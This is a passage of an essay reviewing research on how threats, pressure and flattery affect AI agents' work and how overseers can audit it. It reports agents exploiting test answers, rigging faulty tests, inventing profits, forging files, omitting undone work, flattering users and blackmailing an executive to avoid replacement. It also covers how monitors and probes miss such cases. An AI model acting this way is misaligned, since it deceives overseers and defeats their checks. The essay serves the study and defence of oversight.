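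Testing four prompts would separate the effect of the method from that of the wording: the method with trusting words, the method with threats, trusting words alone, and threats alone. If the method is responsible for the improvement, the two prompts that include it should do about equally well. Until someone runs that comparison, the study is better evidence for giving an agent a good procedure than for telling it that you trust it.

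The counts in Study 1 are also inconsistent. WUJI says that total problems include hidden ones, but reports 33 total problems and 51 hidden ones for the trust-based prompt. The hidden count exceeds the total in all nine jobs. WUJI's central claim, that trust makes an agent find fewer problems overall but more hidden ones, is based on these numbers. In Study 2, where the counts are consistent, the agent given the trust-based prompt found more problems overall and more hidden ones.

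The significance test for hidden problems in Study 1 contains another error. WUJI reports a Wilcoxon statistic of 45, the sum of the ranks 1 to 9, which requires a difference in all nine jobs. One job was a tie, with five hidden problems for each prompt, so the highest possible value is 36. The difference would still be statistically significant with the correct value, but the underlying counts would still be inconsistent.

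WUJI wrote the trust-based prompt, chose the jobs and decided which problems counted as hidden, without a second judge. Nobody independently assessed how serious the problems were. In Study 2, the trust-based prompt gave a reviewer 14 more problems to read for every nine jobs, but some may have been trivial, so the longer list wasn't necessarily better.

WUJI also counts going beyond the stated task as a success, though an overseer may find it a nuisance. The agent with the trust-based prompt did this in all nine jobs in Study 1. That is welcome in an open-ended search for faults, but Mittal and colleagues found hundreds of complaints about agents that worked outside their assigned task.

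### What the tests can and can't settle

Threats produced no dependable gain in any of these tests, and Meincke and colleagues found none from tips either. Pressure worsened performance on LiveCodeBench, and threats slightly reduced correctness in the Google study. Research on workers also found that pressure is a poor tactic, though perhaps for different reasons. The evidence that encouragement helps is weaker, because it comes mainly from a prompt that also taught the agent how to debug.

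Discouragement has a more consistent effect than threats, rewards or encouragement. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put ten short statements before a varied set of tasks and gave them to five older models. Offers of money, threats of punishment and encouragement had mixed effects on the work. Calling the task meaningless, or saying that effort would make no difference, reliably reduced both effort and quality, as judged by another language model. One statement included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which a model could follow as an instruction, so the effect needn't involve anything like low morale. An overseer who tells an agent that a job is probably hopeless may get a poor attempt.

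The age of the models limits all these conclusions. Meincke and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Deaconu and colleagues left out commercial models. Even Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models in these tests, has several successors. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but in Dobariya and Kumar's tests, ChatGPT-5-nano lost far more accuracy under threat than the older GPT-4o.

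Short tests may also miss effects that build up over a long job. Suppose a job has 50 steps, any one of which can ruin it, and a threat lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. A test of single steps would need thousands of trials to detect the difference, yet the chance of finishing the job without an error would fall from about 61% to 36%. The loss could be much smaller for an agent that can run tests, because it will catch some of its own mistakes.

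Overseers can test prompts on their own agents, but casual experience is unreliable evidence. People tend to threaten an agent after it has failed. If a new attempt at fixing a bug succeeds 40% of the time whatever the prompt, 40% of the attempts made after a threat will succeed too, and the threat will seem to have worked. A fair test assigns the wording at random before the first attempt. An overseer would need about 900 jobs with each prompt to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 85%. Detecting a drop as large as ChatGPT-5-nano's would take only about 220.

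## Whether pressure and manipulation make the work harder to audit

Threats don't reliably improve an agent's work, but they could still do harm by leading an agent to cut corners and hide it. For that to happen, the threats must change what the agent does, the agent must misstate or omit what it did in its report, and the overseer must fail to notice.

Suppose an agent cheats on 40 of 1,000 jobs, for example by hard-coding the answer that a test expects. It discloses half of these cases in its reports, and the overseer deals with them. The overseer misses 60% of the other 20, so 12 get through. Now suppose pressure raises the number of cheats to 60, the share the agent hides to 70%, and the share of hidden cases the overseer misses to 70%. About 29 cases now get through, more than twice as many, even though none of the three figures rose by more than half.

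If pressure increased only the cheating, 18 cases would go undetected. The overseer would have more to fix, but each case would be as easy to find as before. So whether pressure makes work harder to audit depends mostly on how it affects reports and detection, and researchers have studied detection least.

### Pressure to raise a score

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argue in *Goals Gone Wild* that demanding, specific targets can push people into misconduct. In one of their examples, Sears told its car-repair staff in the early 1990s to bring in $147 an hour, and staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. The goal-setting researchers Edwin Locke and Gary Latham replied that the paper relied too much on anecdotes. But a 2004 experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma provides some support. People made words from jumbled letters and reported their own scores. Those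 with a specific target overstated their scores more than those told to do their best, especially when they had narrowly missed it.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, put coding agents in a similar position. Each agent had to improve a program that makes predictions, such as which Titanic passengers survived. The agent's workspace included test examples with the correct answers. For up to 30 rounds, a user told the agent its score on those examples and asked for a better one. An agent could raise this public score by copying the answers or training on them, so the researchers also measured performance on hidden examples.

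Thirteen agents each attempted 34 tasks three times, and they exploited the answers in 403 of the 1,326 runs. (The paper's conclusion gives 462.) Every task was exploited at least once, and only one agent never exploited the answers. Agents that performed better on the hidden examples also tended to exploit more.

All these runs used insistent messages, so the evidence about pressure comes from a smaller test. In that test, four agents each did three tasks four times, once with each of four kinds of message.

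| Tone of the user's messages | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Ranking on hidden examples (0 to 1, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle ("Please try another clean improvement") | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm ("Beat the current best") | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Insistent ("This still is not enough!!!") | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Hostile, with swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

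The difference between gentle and insistent messages is probably real. If tone made no difference, a gap as large as the one at round 5 would arise about 4% of the time. The apparent improvement with hostile messages could easily be chance, since a gap that large would arise about 20% of the time.

Such an exploit damages an audit even if the agent never lies, because the overseer's main signal stops measuring quality. In a preliminary test with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the public score reached 100% in all ten runs, while accuracy on hidden examples stayed near 81%. The GPT models mostly copied the answers, and a perfect score may make an overseer suspicious. The Claude models more often trained on the answers, which could leave a score that looks like real progress.

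A clear rule helped a great deal. With the insistent messages and no rule, agents exploited the answers in all 12 runs. When the prompt explicitly forbade using the answers for training, tuning or direct prediction, they did so in only one. With so few runs, the true rate could be almost 40%, which would still be a large improvement. When a softer reminder told agents to treat the answers as a test set rather than as training data, they still exploited them in nine runs. In one of those, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers and then copied them into its submission.

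### Threats and impossible tasks

The users in that study demanded better scores, which is different from threatening to replace the agent. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested threats more directly. Agents had to write short functions, each with five tests, one of them faulty, as in Vaid's experiments. For example, a function for recognising palindromes was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

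Some agents received only the task, some were told they had repeatedly failed it, and others were told that failure would mean shutdown. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. The effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests.

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) reports a larger version of the experiment, which gave the same 20 tasks to 44 model versions under the same three conditions. Across 2,640 attempts, the model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure together explained 5%. Later versions cheated less, although one family of models cheated at high rates in every version. The choice of model therefore seems to affect cheating more than pressure does, as it did for correct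 code.

These results conflict less with the findings about public scores than they seem to. Pressure has little room to change the cheating rate of a model that never cheats or always does. Each attempt was also short, typically seven actions, whereas Chen and colleagues' users kept pushing for many rounds and mainly changed how soon an agent cheated. Repeated failure may matter more than threats. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes repeated failure as the only pressure that raised cheating in the earlier study.

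A small student experiment also suggests that impossibility matters more than the threat. Four models had to sort a list within a time limit, and the students tightened it until no program could meet it without cheating. No model cheated while the task was feasible. Once it was impossible, GPT-5 mini cheated every time, with or without a threat. The other three tended to cheat somewhat more when failure meant replacement or reduced autonomy, but the students ran each condition only once per model.

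The dramatic language around the threat may have contributed too. When the students toned it down and removed phrases such as "Be creative and strategic", Claude Opus 4 went from ten cheats in 24 runs to one in 36. But Llama 4 Maverick's count rose from two to five, so toning down the language doesn't reliably reduce cheating.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a possible reason why repeated failure matters. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pattern of internal activity linked to the word "desperate" grew stronger after each failed attempt at a programming task, peaked as the model considered cheating, and subsided when the cheat passed the tests. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the model cheat more, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less. In another test, an early version of the model blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement in 22% of runs. Strengthening "desperate"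 raised that rate.

But a typed threat may barely activate the pattern, so its effect could differ from that of strengthening the pattern directly. To connect the two, researchers would have to measure the pattern's activation under ordinary and threatening prompts, then check whether it accounts for any change in cheating.

### What the agent admits

In the 1990s the management scholar Amy Edmondson compared drug error rates across hospital units, expecting better-led teams to make fewer errors. Those teams had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to their nurses being more willing to report mistakes, while nurses elsewhere feared the consequences. A hospital that judged its units by reported errors would therefore have rewarded the ones that hid them. Edmondson later developed the idea of psychological safety, the shared belief that people can speak up without being punished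 or embarrassed.

Agents also leave problems out of their reports. The three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment clearly disclosed the faulty test in only 27% of attempts, although they recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95%. So they usually had the information the overseer needed. But the 27% covers attempts with and without pressure, so it doesn't show that pressure made the agents less candid.

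*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. The agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify, under pressures such as an order from an authority, a threat to their future use or a corrupted file. In one task, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The dishonest run scored higher on task completion.

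Rates of misleading reports ranged from 0 of 472 runs for Claude Opus 5 to 114 of 459 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 83% of the cases the researchers could classify were plainly false statements, which an overseer can check against the log. Nearly all the rest were omissions. In a Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs the user wanted but stopped removing others after it received a notice threatening its future eligibility. It marked the task complete and described only the additions. Every sentence in such a report can be true, so the overseer has to compare the report with the original request.

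Many of the misleading reports came from tasks with authority orders or corrupted files or tools. Zhang and colleagues caution that their categories differ in size, so the counts don't show which kind of pressure is riskier or that any of them causes deception. They also tested whether the timing of an order matters. Gemini 3.8 Flash misled the user in 24 of 24 runs when the order arrived at the start, and in 12 of 23 when it arrived two turns later. But they had chosen those 24 tasks because the model had already been deceptive on them with the early order, so some decline was likely even if timing had no effect.

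*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested threats of dismissal. Four older models each worked as a company's financial manager five times. The instructions said that the agent would be dismissed after consecutive losses and that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made money for two years and then lost money for three. All 40 reports on the profitable years were accurate, but 31 of the 60 on the loss-making years contained invented profits. The agents also overwrote the original figures 23 times. Three of the four models denied changing the data when the researchers asked, even when shown the evidence.

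An auditor who compared such a report with the company's files would find that they matched, so the overseer needs a copy of the original data that the agent can't edit. The experiment shows that agents falsified bad news, but because the threat was present in every year, it doesn't show whether the threat made them do it. An agent that wasn't threatened with dismissal might still invent profits to satisfy the board.

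In a separate test, Lu and colleagues added text to written dilemmas in which a model could protect itself by doing something harmful. The added text stressed the model's mission and said that, once shut down, it would be a "useless entity". Harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4% for one small Qwen model and from 4.1% to 9.9% for a small Llama model. Every dilemma already put the model's survival at risk, so the comparison measures the effect of the added text but doesn't show how the models would choose without any pressure. The models also only had to choose a harmful option on paper, which is easier than carrying it out.

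*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-using agents on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair were identical except that one added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive without being caught, or a conflict between goals. In tasks where agents had to report what a tool had done, GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive in 2.2% of the neutral versions and 36.8% of the versions with one of these additions. The rate of deception rose for all nine models and all three types of task, by about 42 percentage points on average.

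In the tool tasks, pressure produced the lowest deception rate of the four conditions in seven of the nine models, and incentives produced the highest in eight. Promising an agent that the best-looking result will win may therefore be riskier than threatening it.

Surprisingly, Claude Opus 5 deceived less when Xu and colleagues added more manipulation. It deceived in 58.7% of tasks with an incentive and refused in 24.2%. When they added pressure, conflict and opportunity, it deceived in 19.3% and refused in 57.0%. The model seems to have recognised obvious manipulation, and a refusal is at least easy for an overseer to see.

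Claude Opus 5 misled nobody in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it was deceptive in 36% to 83% of Xu and colleagues' tasks with an inducement, depending on the type of task. The tasks and the rules for judging them differ a great deal. Some of Xu and colleagues' inducements also come close to asking for deception. In one, a department tells the agent to keep an insurance assessment's original conclusion without reopening the review, although the evidence has changed. Obedience may explain part of Xu and colleagues' result. The increase between paired tasks is therefore more informative than either study's overall rate.

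### When telling an agent to be honest fails

*TRILEMMA* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a case where a rule against lying didn't fix misleading reports, even though an explicit rule had nearly ended the exploitation of public scores. Four employees had their agents divide up some work. Alice and Carol each privately refused to work with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them had to, and their agents had instructions to keep private matters confidential. Another agent kept asking why nobody would take the job with Bob.

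Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave a false reason or presented a true but minor consideration as the real one. In a version with stricter confidentiality rules, about 30 of 100 agents made false claims, with or without the added instruction "never lie on Alice's behalf". But with the instruction, the number that did so without admitting in their reasoning that the claim was false rose from 9 to 16. These are small numbers, but if the effect is real, the instruction made the deception harder to catch by monitoring the agents' reasoning.

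Confidentiality instructions made agents much less likely to reveal the secret, but some agents turned to deception instead. The share that revealed the secret fell from 71% with no such instruction to 1% with a strict one, while the share that avoided deception fell from 38% to 21%.

This probably explains why the rule about public scores was more successful. It named a specific action, and an agent that obeyed could still do its job by improving the program. "Never lie" is easier to argue around, and many of Taraz and colleagues' agents persuaded themselves that a misleading statement wasn't a lie. An honest agent also had to reveal the secret, refuse to explain itself or give up what its employee wanted. (These agents were deceiving their employees' colleagues, and the same agents might behave differently towards their own overseers.)

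Ozer and Nti resolved the conflict in their programming tasks by telling agents, in one sentence, that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. No agent then cheated in 280 attempts, even though some of the models had previously cheated most of the time. A good instruction therefore covers what the agent should do when it can't meet every demand.

Seeing a teammate admit failure may also make agents less likely to cheat. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty told every agent in their team experiment that it had already failed three times. When a teammate posted that it had left the faulty test failing and explained this in its report, 55.7% of agents cheated, compared with 62.9% when the teammate was silent. This resembles psychological safety, where a colleague shows that admitting failure is acceptable, but the message may simply have made agents aware that they could report the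 failure.

### What the overseer notices

Research on people suggests that harsh managers learn less about what is going wrong. Psychologists call sustained, non-physical hostility from a boss "abusive supervision". Xu, Loi and Lam (2015), in *The Bad Boss Takes It All*, linked it to employee silence, in which workers keep concerns and useful information to themselves, and found that emotional exhaustion helped explain the link. A manager who hears of no problems may conclude that the harsh approach is working.

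No published experiment appears to have given some AI agents threatening prompts and others neutral ones, then measured how many of the resulting faults human reviewers catch. The evidence that pressure makes faults harder to catch is therefore indirect.

The closest study is *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people oversaw agents at work. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but when a defect caused no visible failure, they never produced the evidence that would have exposed it. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied considerably. Visible failures could prompt them to look more closely, but the effect didn't always last.

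Cheating often hides a failure that an overseer would otherwise see. When a test is impossible to pass honestly, an honest agent leaves it failing and explains why, but a cheating agent gets it to pass anyway, so the overseer sees only passing tests. If pressure increases this kind of cheating, overseers should miss more faults, even if the tone of the reports stays the same. That prediction is reasonable, but nobody has measured it.

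Software monitors face similar difficulties. In the student experiment, an AI monitor that saw only the code changes often mistook Claude Opus 4's cheating for a bug fix, because the model had relaxed an unreasonable time limit. When the monitor could also see the model's reasoning, it could catch most cheating but raised more false alarms, for example when an agent considered cheating and decided against it.

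Reasoning isn't a dependable guide either. When Sofroniew and colleagues weakened the "calm" pattern, the model's cheating came with obvious outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical. A monitor that looks for signs of panic would miss those cases.

Another approach is to read a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern. Zhang and colleagues replayed agents' transcripts through a separate open-weight model and trained probes on its activity. When set to raise false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, the probe for false statements caught 57% of the runs that contained one. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, about 28% of honest runs would trigger at least one. When the false alarm rate was lowered to 1%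 of ordinary turns, the probe caught only 19% of the dishonest runs.

A direct test with human reviewers would not be difficult to design. Researchers could assign prompts to agents at random, plant the same opportunities to cheat in every job, and give the finished work to reviewers who don't know which prompt the agent received. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of faulty jobs that reviewers catch, the researchers would need about 390 faulty jobs for each prompt. They should also record how many faults agents produce under each prompt, because reviewers could catch a smaller share of the faults but still miss fewer if the agents produced fewer.

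### Flattery directed at the overseer

Subordinates can also manipulate their bosses. In *Set Up for a Fall*, Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern (2011) found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues thought more highly of their own strategic judgement. They were also less likely to change strategy when their companies performed poorly.

Language models do something similar for a different reason. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants gave more favourable feedback on a text when the user said they liked it. It also found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Developers use such preferences in training, so a model can learn to flatter even if it has no motive, such as promotion, for doing so.

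The overseer can be misled in the same way whatever the cause. Suppose one plan in five is bad, and an agent reviewing the plans approves 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Its approval then lowers the chance that a plan is bad from 20% to about 7%. If the overseer shows that they like their own plan, and the agent then approves 80% of the bad plans, the same approval lowers the chance only to about 17%.

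Praise and politeness towards an agent may add to this problem, since the Google study found more sycophancy with both polite and sarcastic prompts. An overseer can ask for a review without saying who wrote the plan or what answer they hope for. They can also ignore compliments in an agent's report and look for claims they can check, such as which tests ran and which parts are unfinished.

### Urgency without manipulation

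An overseer can still be open about deadlines and reject poor work. Suppose a customer's system changes over at five o'clock. The overseer can say so and tell the agent to leave out the reports page if time runs short. Threatening to replace the agent if it isn't finished by five doesn't help it choose what to drop, and makes an honest report of unfinished work look like the worst possible answer.

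The existing experiments don't clearly separate ordinary facts about a job from threats. Xu and colleagues' category of pressure includes time limits and high stakes as well as penalties. An agent usually can't tell whether a deadline is real, so an invented deadline should have the same effect as a true one with the same wording. The invented deadline is worse because the agent may sacrifice something for no reason. For example, it might reasonably skip the slow tests if it is told that a demonstration starts in ten minutes.

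Invented threats can also make an agent's behaviour less informative. In the students' original experiment, Claude Opus 4 remarked in eight of 24 runs that the situation might be a test, most often when the prompt threatened to replace it. After the students toned down the language, they found no clear cases of such remarks. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, an overseer who makes dramatic threats learns less about how it behaves on ordinary work.

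Real constraints can lead to false reports too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowance of Gmail searches before deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. The limit was part of the task, and nobody had threatened the agent. An overseer who sets a strict limit or a high standard should therefore also give the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as listing what remains undone and why. AI managers need the same option, since two of the models in Manager Coercion Bench mostly stopped claiming false success once they could report failure.

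## Where AI agents differ from employees

Giving a subordinate an acceptable way to report failure is ordinary good management, and it seems to help with agents too. The best evidence on how far a manager's other skills carry over comes from an experiment in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), in which 249 people each led six teams of people and six teams of AI followers. Every team had to solve a puzzle, such as why a machine had broken down. The leader and three followers each held some of the clues, and the followers could talk only to the leader, so the leader had to get the missing clues from them, decide which mattered and settle on an answer.

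People who got good results from human teams usually got good results from AI teams too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for the luck in scores based on a few puzzles. Being good at puzzles explains part of this, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after the researchers adjusted for reasoning ability, typing speed and skill at solving similar puzzles alone.

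With both human and AI followers, successful leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, while writing more words made no difference. A positive tone was clearly linked to better results with human followers, but the link was about half as strong with AI followers. This fits the hypothesis that findings about information carry over to AI agents better than findings about workers' psychology do.

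The study provides little evidence about auditing, because no follower had a reason to mislead the leader. Some clues were irrelevant, but none were false. The AI followers ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and did no work that could go wrong. Someone could be excellent at getting information from a team and still accept a report of tests that never ran. The differences between agents and employees matter more for auditing than for getting information.

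### Copies share mistakes

Managers ask for a second opinion because two people rarely overlook exactly the same things. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each reviewer's misses have a cause that all three share, such as a false belief about how a payment program rounds numbers, 5% of faults get past everyone for that reason. Out of 1,000 faults, that leaves about 50 undetected instead of 1, and a fourth reviewer with the same false belief won't catch any of them.

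Three copies of one model are likely to share many such causes, and even different models have much in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

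Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. When they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different developers.

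The invented example with three reviewers implies a correlation of about 0.47, which is slightly high for a panel of different models but may be too low for three copies of one model. Kohli's task was also very different from code review, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

People share mistakes too. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would provide between four and six independent votes, which is more than the models would. This comparison probably favors people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people make counted as correct.

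Mixing models from different developers is the obvious remedy, but it does less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If each model misses a share p of the false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both miss

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

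When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table below shows the results of the formula for two reviewers at those correlations.

| Each reviewer misses | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% |
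| 10% | 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.36 (same family) | 2.0% |

Halving each reviewer's error rate helps much more than pairing reviewers from different families. The benefit of mixing families was even smaller in the researchers' data. Both reviewers accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family, and under a second way of reading the activity, same-family pairs did slightly better. An overseer choosing a second reviewer should therefore look for accuracy first.

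Voting also can't produce a correct answer when every member of the team is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and every one failed on the same 17 (5.2%). Any system that picks one of the models' answers must also fail on those 17.

Five agents agreeing that a change is safe is much weaker evidence than five colleagues agreeing. A different kind of check, such as running the program or asking someone who knows how customers use it, adds more evidence than asking a sixth agent. Gorbett and colleagues describe an easy test that needs no answer key, which is to ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error. The test misses models that are consistently wrong, so passing it proves little.

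One advantage of shared mistakes is that finding one helps the overseer find the rest. If an agent has misread a date format, other agents on the same model have probably misread it too, so the overseer can search all their work for that error. Employees would be more likely to make different mistakes from one another.

### Rerunning the past

When an employee makes a bad decision, a manager can ask about it but can't see what would have happened if the instructions had been clearer. An overseer can test this with an agent because, as Lattimer and colleagues point out, software can roll the agent back, replay it, or fork it into copies that try different things. An agent's state consists mostly of the text it is working from and the files it is changing, and a program can save both.

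For example, an agent told to fix a failing test deletes the test instead. The overseer restores the files and the conversation to just before the deletion and runs the agent 20 times. If it deletes the test in 12 of those runs, something in the set-up is steering it that way. The overseer can then remove one suspect sentence from the instructions, run the agent another 20 times and compare the results. If the agent doesn't delete the test in any of the first 20 runs, the original deletion may have been a fluke, but 20 runs without a deletion are still compatible with a true deletion rate of nearly 14%.

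Researchers rely on repeated runs for the same reason. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed 122 test runs of seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond what the tests allowed, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. A single run could easily have contained none of these actions.

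An overseer can also question a copy of an agent without affecting the original. An employee who is asked why they skipped a check will probably be more careful afterward, so their later work no longer shows how they usually behave. The copy can be deleted after it answers, and the original continues with no record of the question. Like any agent's explanation, the copy's answer may be made up, so changing the suspected cause and rerunning the job gives better evidence.

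Complete records allow audits on a scale that no employer could attempt. After Claude models mistakenly gained access to the open internet during four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for similar incidents. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

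It is reassuring that the search found all four known cases, but a search that recognised only half of all incidents would still do so about one time in 16. And because Claude was reviewing Claude models, the reviewer may have shared some of their blind spots.

Rerunning an agent from a saved state has practical limits too. Restoring the agent doesn't undo its actions, such as sending emails, so reruns need a separate copy of every system it can change. The results will also vary, because models generate text partly at random. And the overseer needs access to the model that did the original work, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

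### Lessons that don't stick

Managers put up with a new employee's mistakes partly because they expect fewer of them next month. Agents often don't improve this way, even with software that gives them memory.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested this with sequences of related jobs. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent prices. A good learner works out the conventions early and needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

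(score with experience − score without) ÷ (best possible score − score without).

The best system captured 25.4% of the possible improvement, which would raise an agent's score from 40 out of 100 without experience to about 55.

That system kept the full history of its earlier work. Special memory tools did no better. GPT-5.4 captured 20.1% with its full history and 20.2% with a tool that stored and retrieved memories automatically, but only 7.8% when it wrote its own notes. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs after feedback contradicted them.

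In a newer test, experience made agents faster but didn't reliably improve their work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through that time, agents that kept their session and files from earlier problems scored about 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than agents without them. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse with experience than without it, perhaps because they were already good enough to have little to gain. In some runs, agents applied an old lesson to a problem it didn't fit.

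Feedback, the closest equivalent to coaching, has helped AI agents only modestly. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 combinations of models and software on series of professional tasks. Diagnostic feedback and another attempt raised the share of completed levels by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though some of that gain may have come from the extra attempt rather than the feedback. *MemoryBench* (2025) also found that memory systems made poor use of feedback, but language models played the users in its tests.

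Correcting an agent in conversation therefore probably fixes only the current job. For the correction to affect later jobs, the overseer has to put it in written instructions that every new session reads, or the developer has to retrain the model, which most overseers can't arrange. Written instructions are also easier to share, since an overseer can give the same file to ten agents at once, whereas a manager has to coach ten employees individually.

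That advantage becomes a problem when the instruction is too general. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes agents that saved lessons from repairing code. Lessons from one type of repair sometimes made the agents worse at other types. When the agents were given only the lessons for the current type of task, their average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In other tests, agents that used every lesson for every task did slightly worse than agents that saved no lessons. An overseer should therefore record where each lesson applies, because "dates in the French customer file put the day first" is safer than "dates put the day first".

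A long file of saved instructions doesn't necessarily mean an agent has been coached well. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that when a language model keeps rewriting and condensing an agent's memory, performance can rise at first and then fall below that of an agent with no memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a saved note, or one better score, doesn't prove a lasting change in behaviour. To test a new instruction, the overseer can rerun the failed job and a few successful ones, each with and without the instruction, and delete it if it makes no difference.

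### When the supplier changes the model

An employee who has done good work for five years will probably do good work next week. People change, but usually slowly, and a manager who sees them every day may notice. An agent's supplier can replace the model behind it overnight, so the agent's past work may be a less reliable guide to how it will perform next week.

Spinellis (2026) warns in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that organisations that depend on outside models are exposed to unannounced changes in behaviour, price, availability and data handling. The essay gives no figures for how often this happens. But in programming experiments by Ozer, Demir and Akbas, the model version explained far more of the variation in cheating than the task or the pressure did, so a version change could substantially alter how much an agent cheats.

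Suppose an overseer has closely audited 300 of an agent's jobs and found no serious faults. If the audits catch every serious fault, this is good evidence that fewer than 1% of the agent's jobs have one. But if the supplier changed the model after job 270, only the last 30 audits apply to the current model, and they can't rule out a fault rate of almost 10%. An overseer who doesn't know about the change will keep relying on all 300 audits.

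Some suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the supplier withdraws it. Chen recorded exact versions for this reason. An overseer can also record the version used for every job and treat a new version somewhat like a new hire, auditing it more at first. A change to the hidden instructions or tools in the software around the model could also alter the agent's behaviour.

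An overseer can keep 50 old jobs with known results and run a new version of an agent on all of them before it starts work. This is an advantage over employers, who can't ask a job candidate to redo the previous employee's last 50 jobs. If the old version passed 46 and the new one passes 38, the overseer can see which jobs went wrong. The test jobs should include cases where the right result was to stop and ask, because a more capable model might finish them when it shouldn't.

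### Work that looks competent

Managers rarely check everything an employee does, and they don't need to, because people show signs when something is wrong. An inexperienced accountant hesitates over basic questions, and someone who hasn't finished a report becomes vague about when it will be ready. Spinellis argues that we have learned to recognise evasion, inexperience and poor judgement in people, but not fabricated evidence, subtly corrupted code or fluent reasoning from a false premise.

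One likely reason is that people find it hard to write clearly about a job they haven't done properly, so a careful report is some evidence of careful work. A language model can write a careful report whether or not it did the work carefully, so its report is much weaker evidence. Overseers shouldn't check an agent's work less because the report is good, though a sloppy report may still be a sign of problems.

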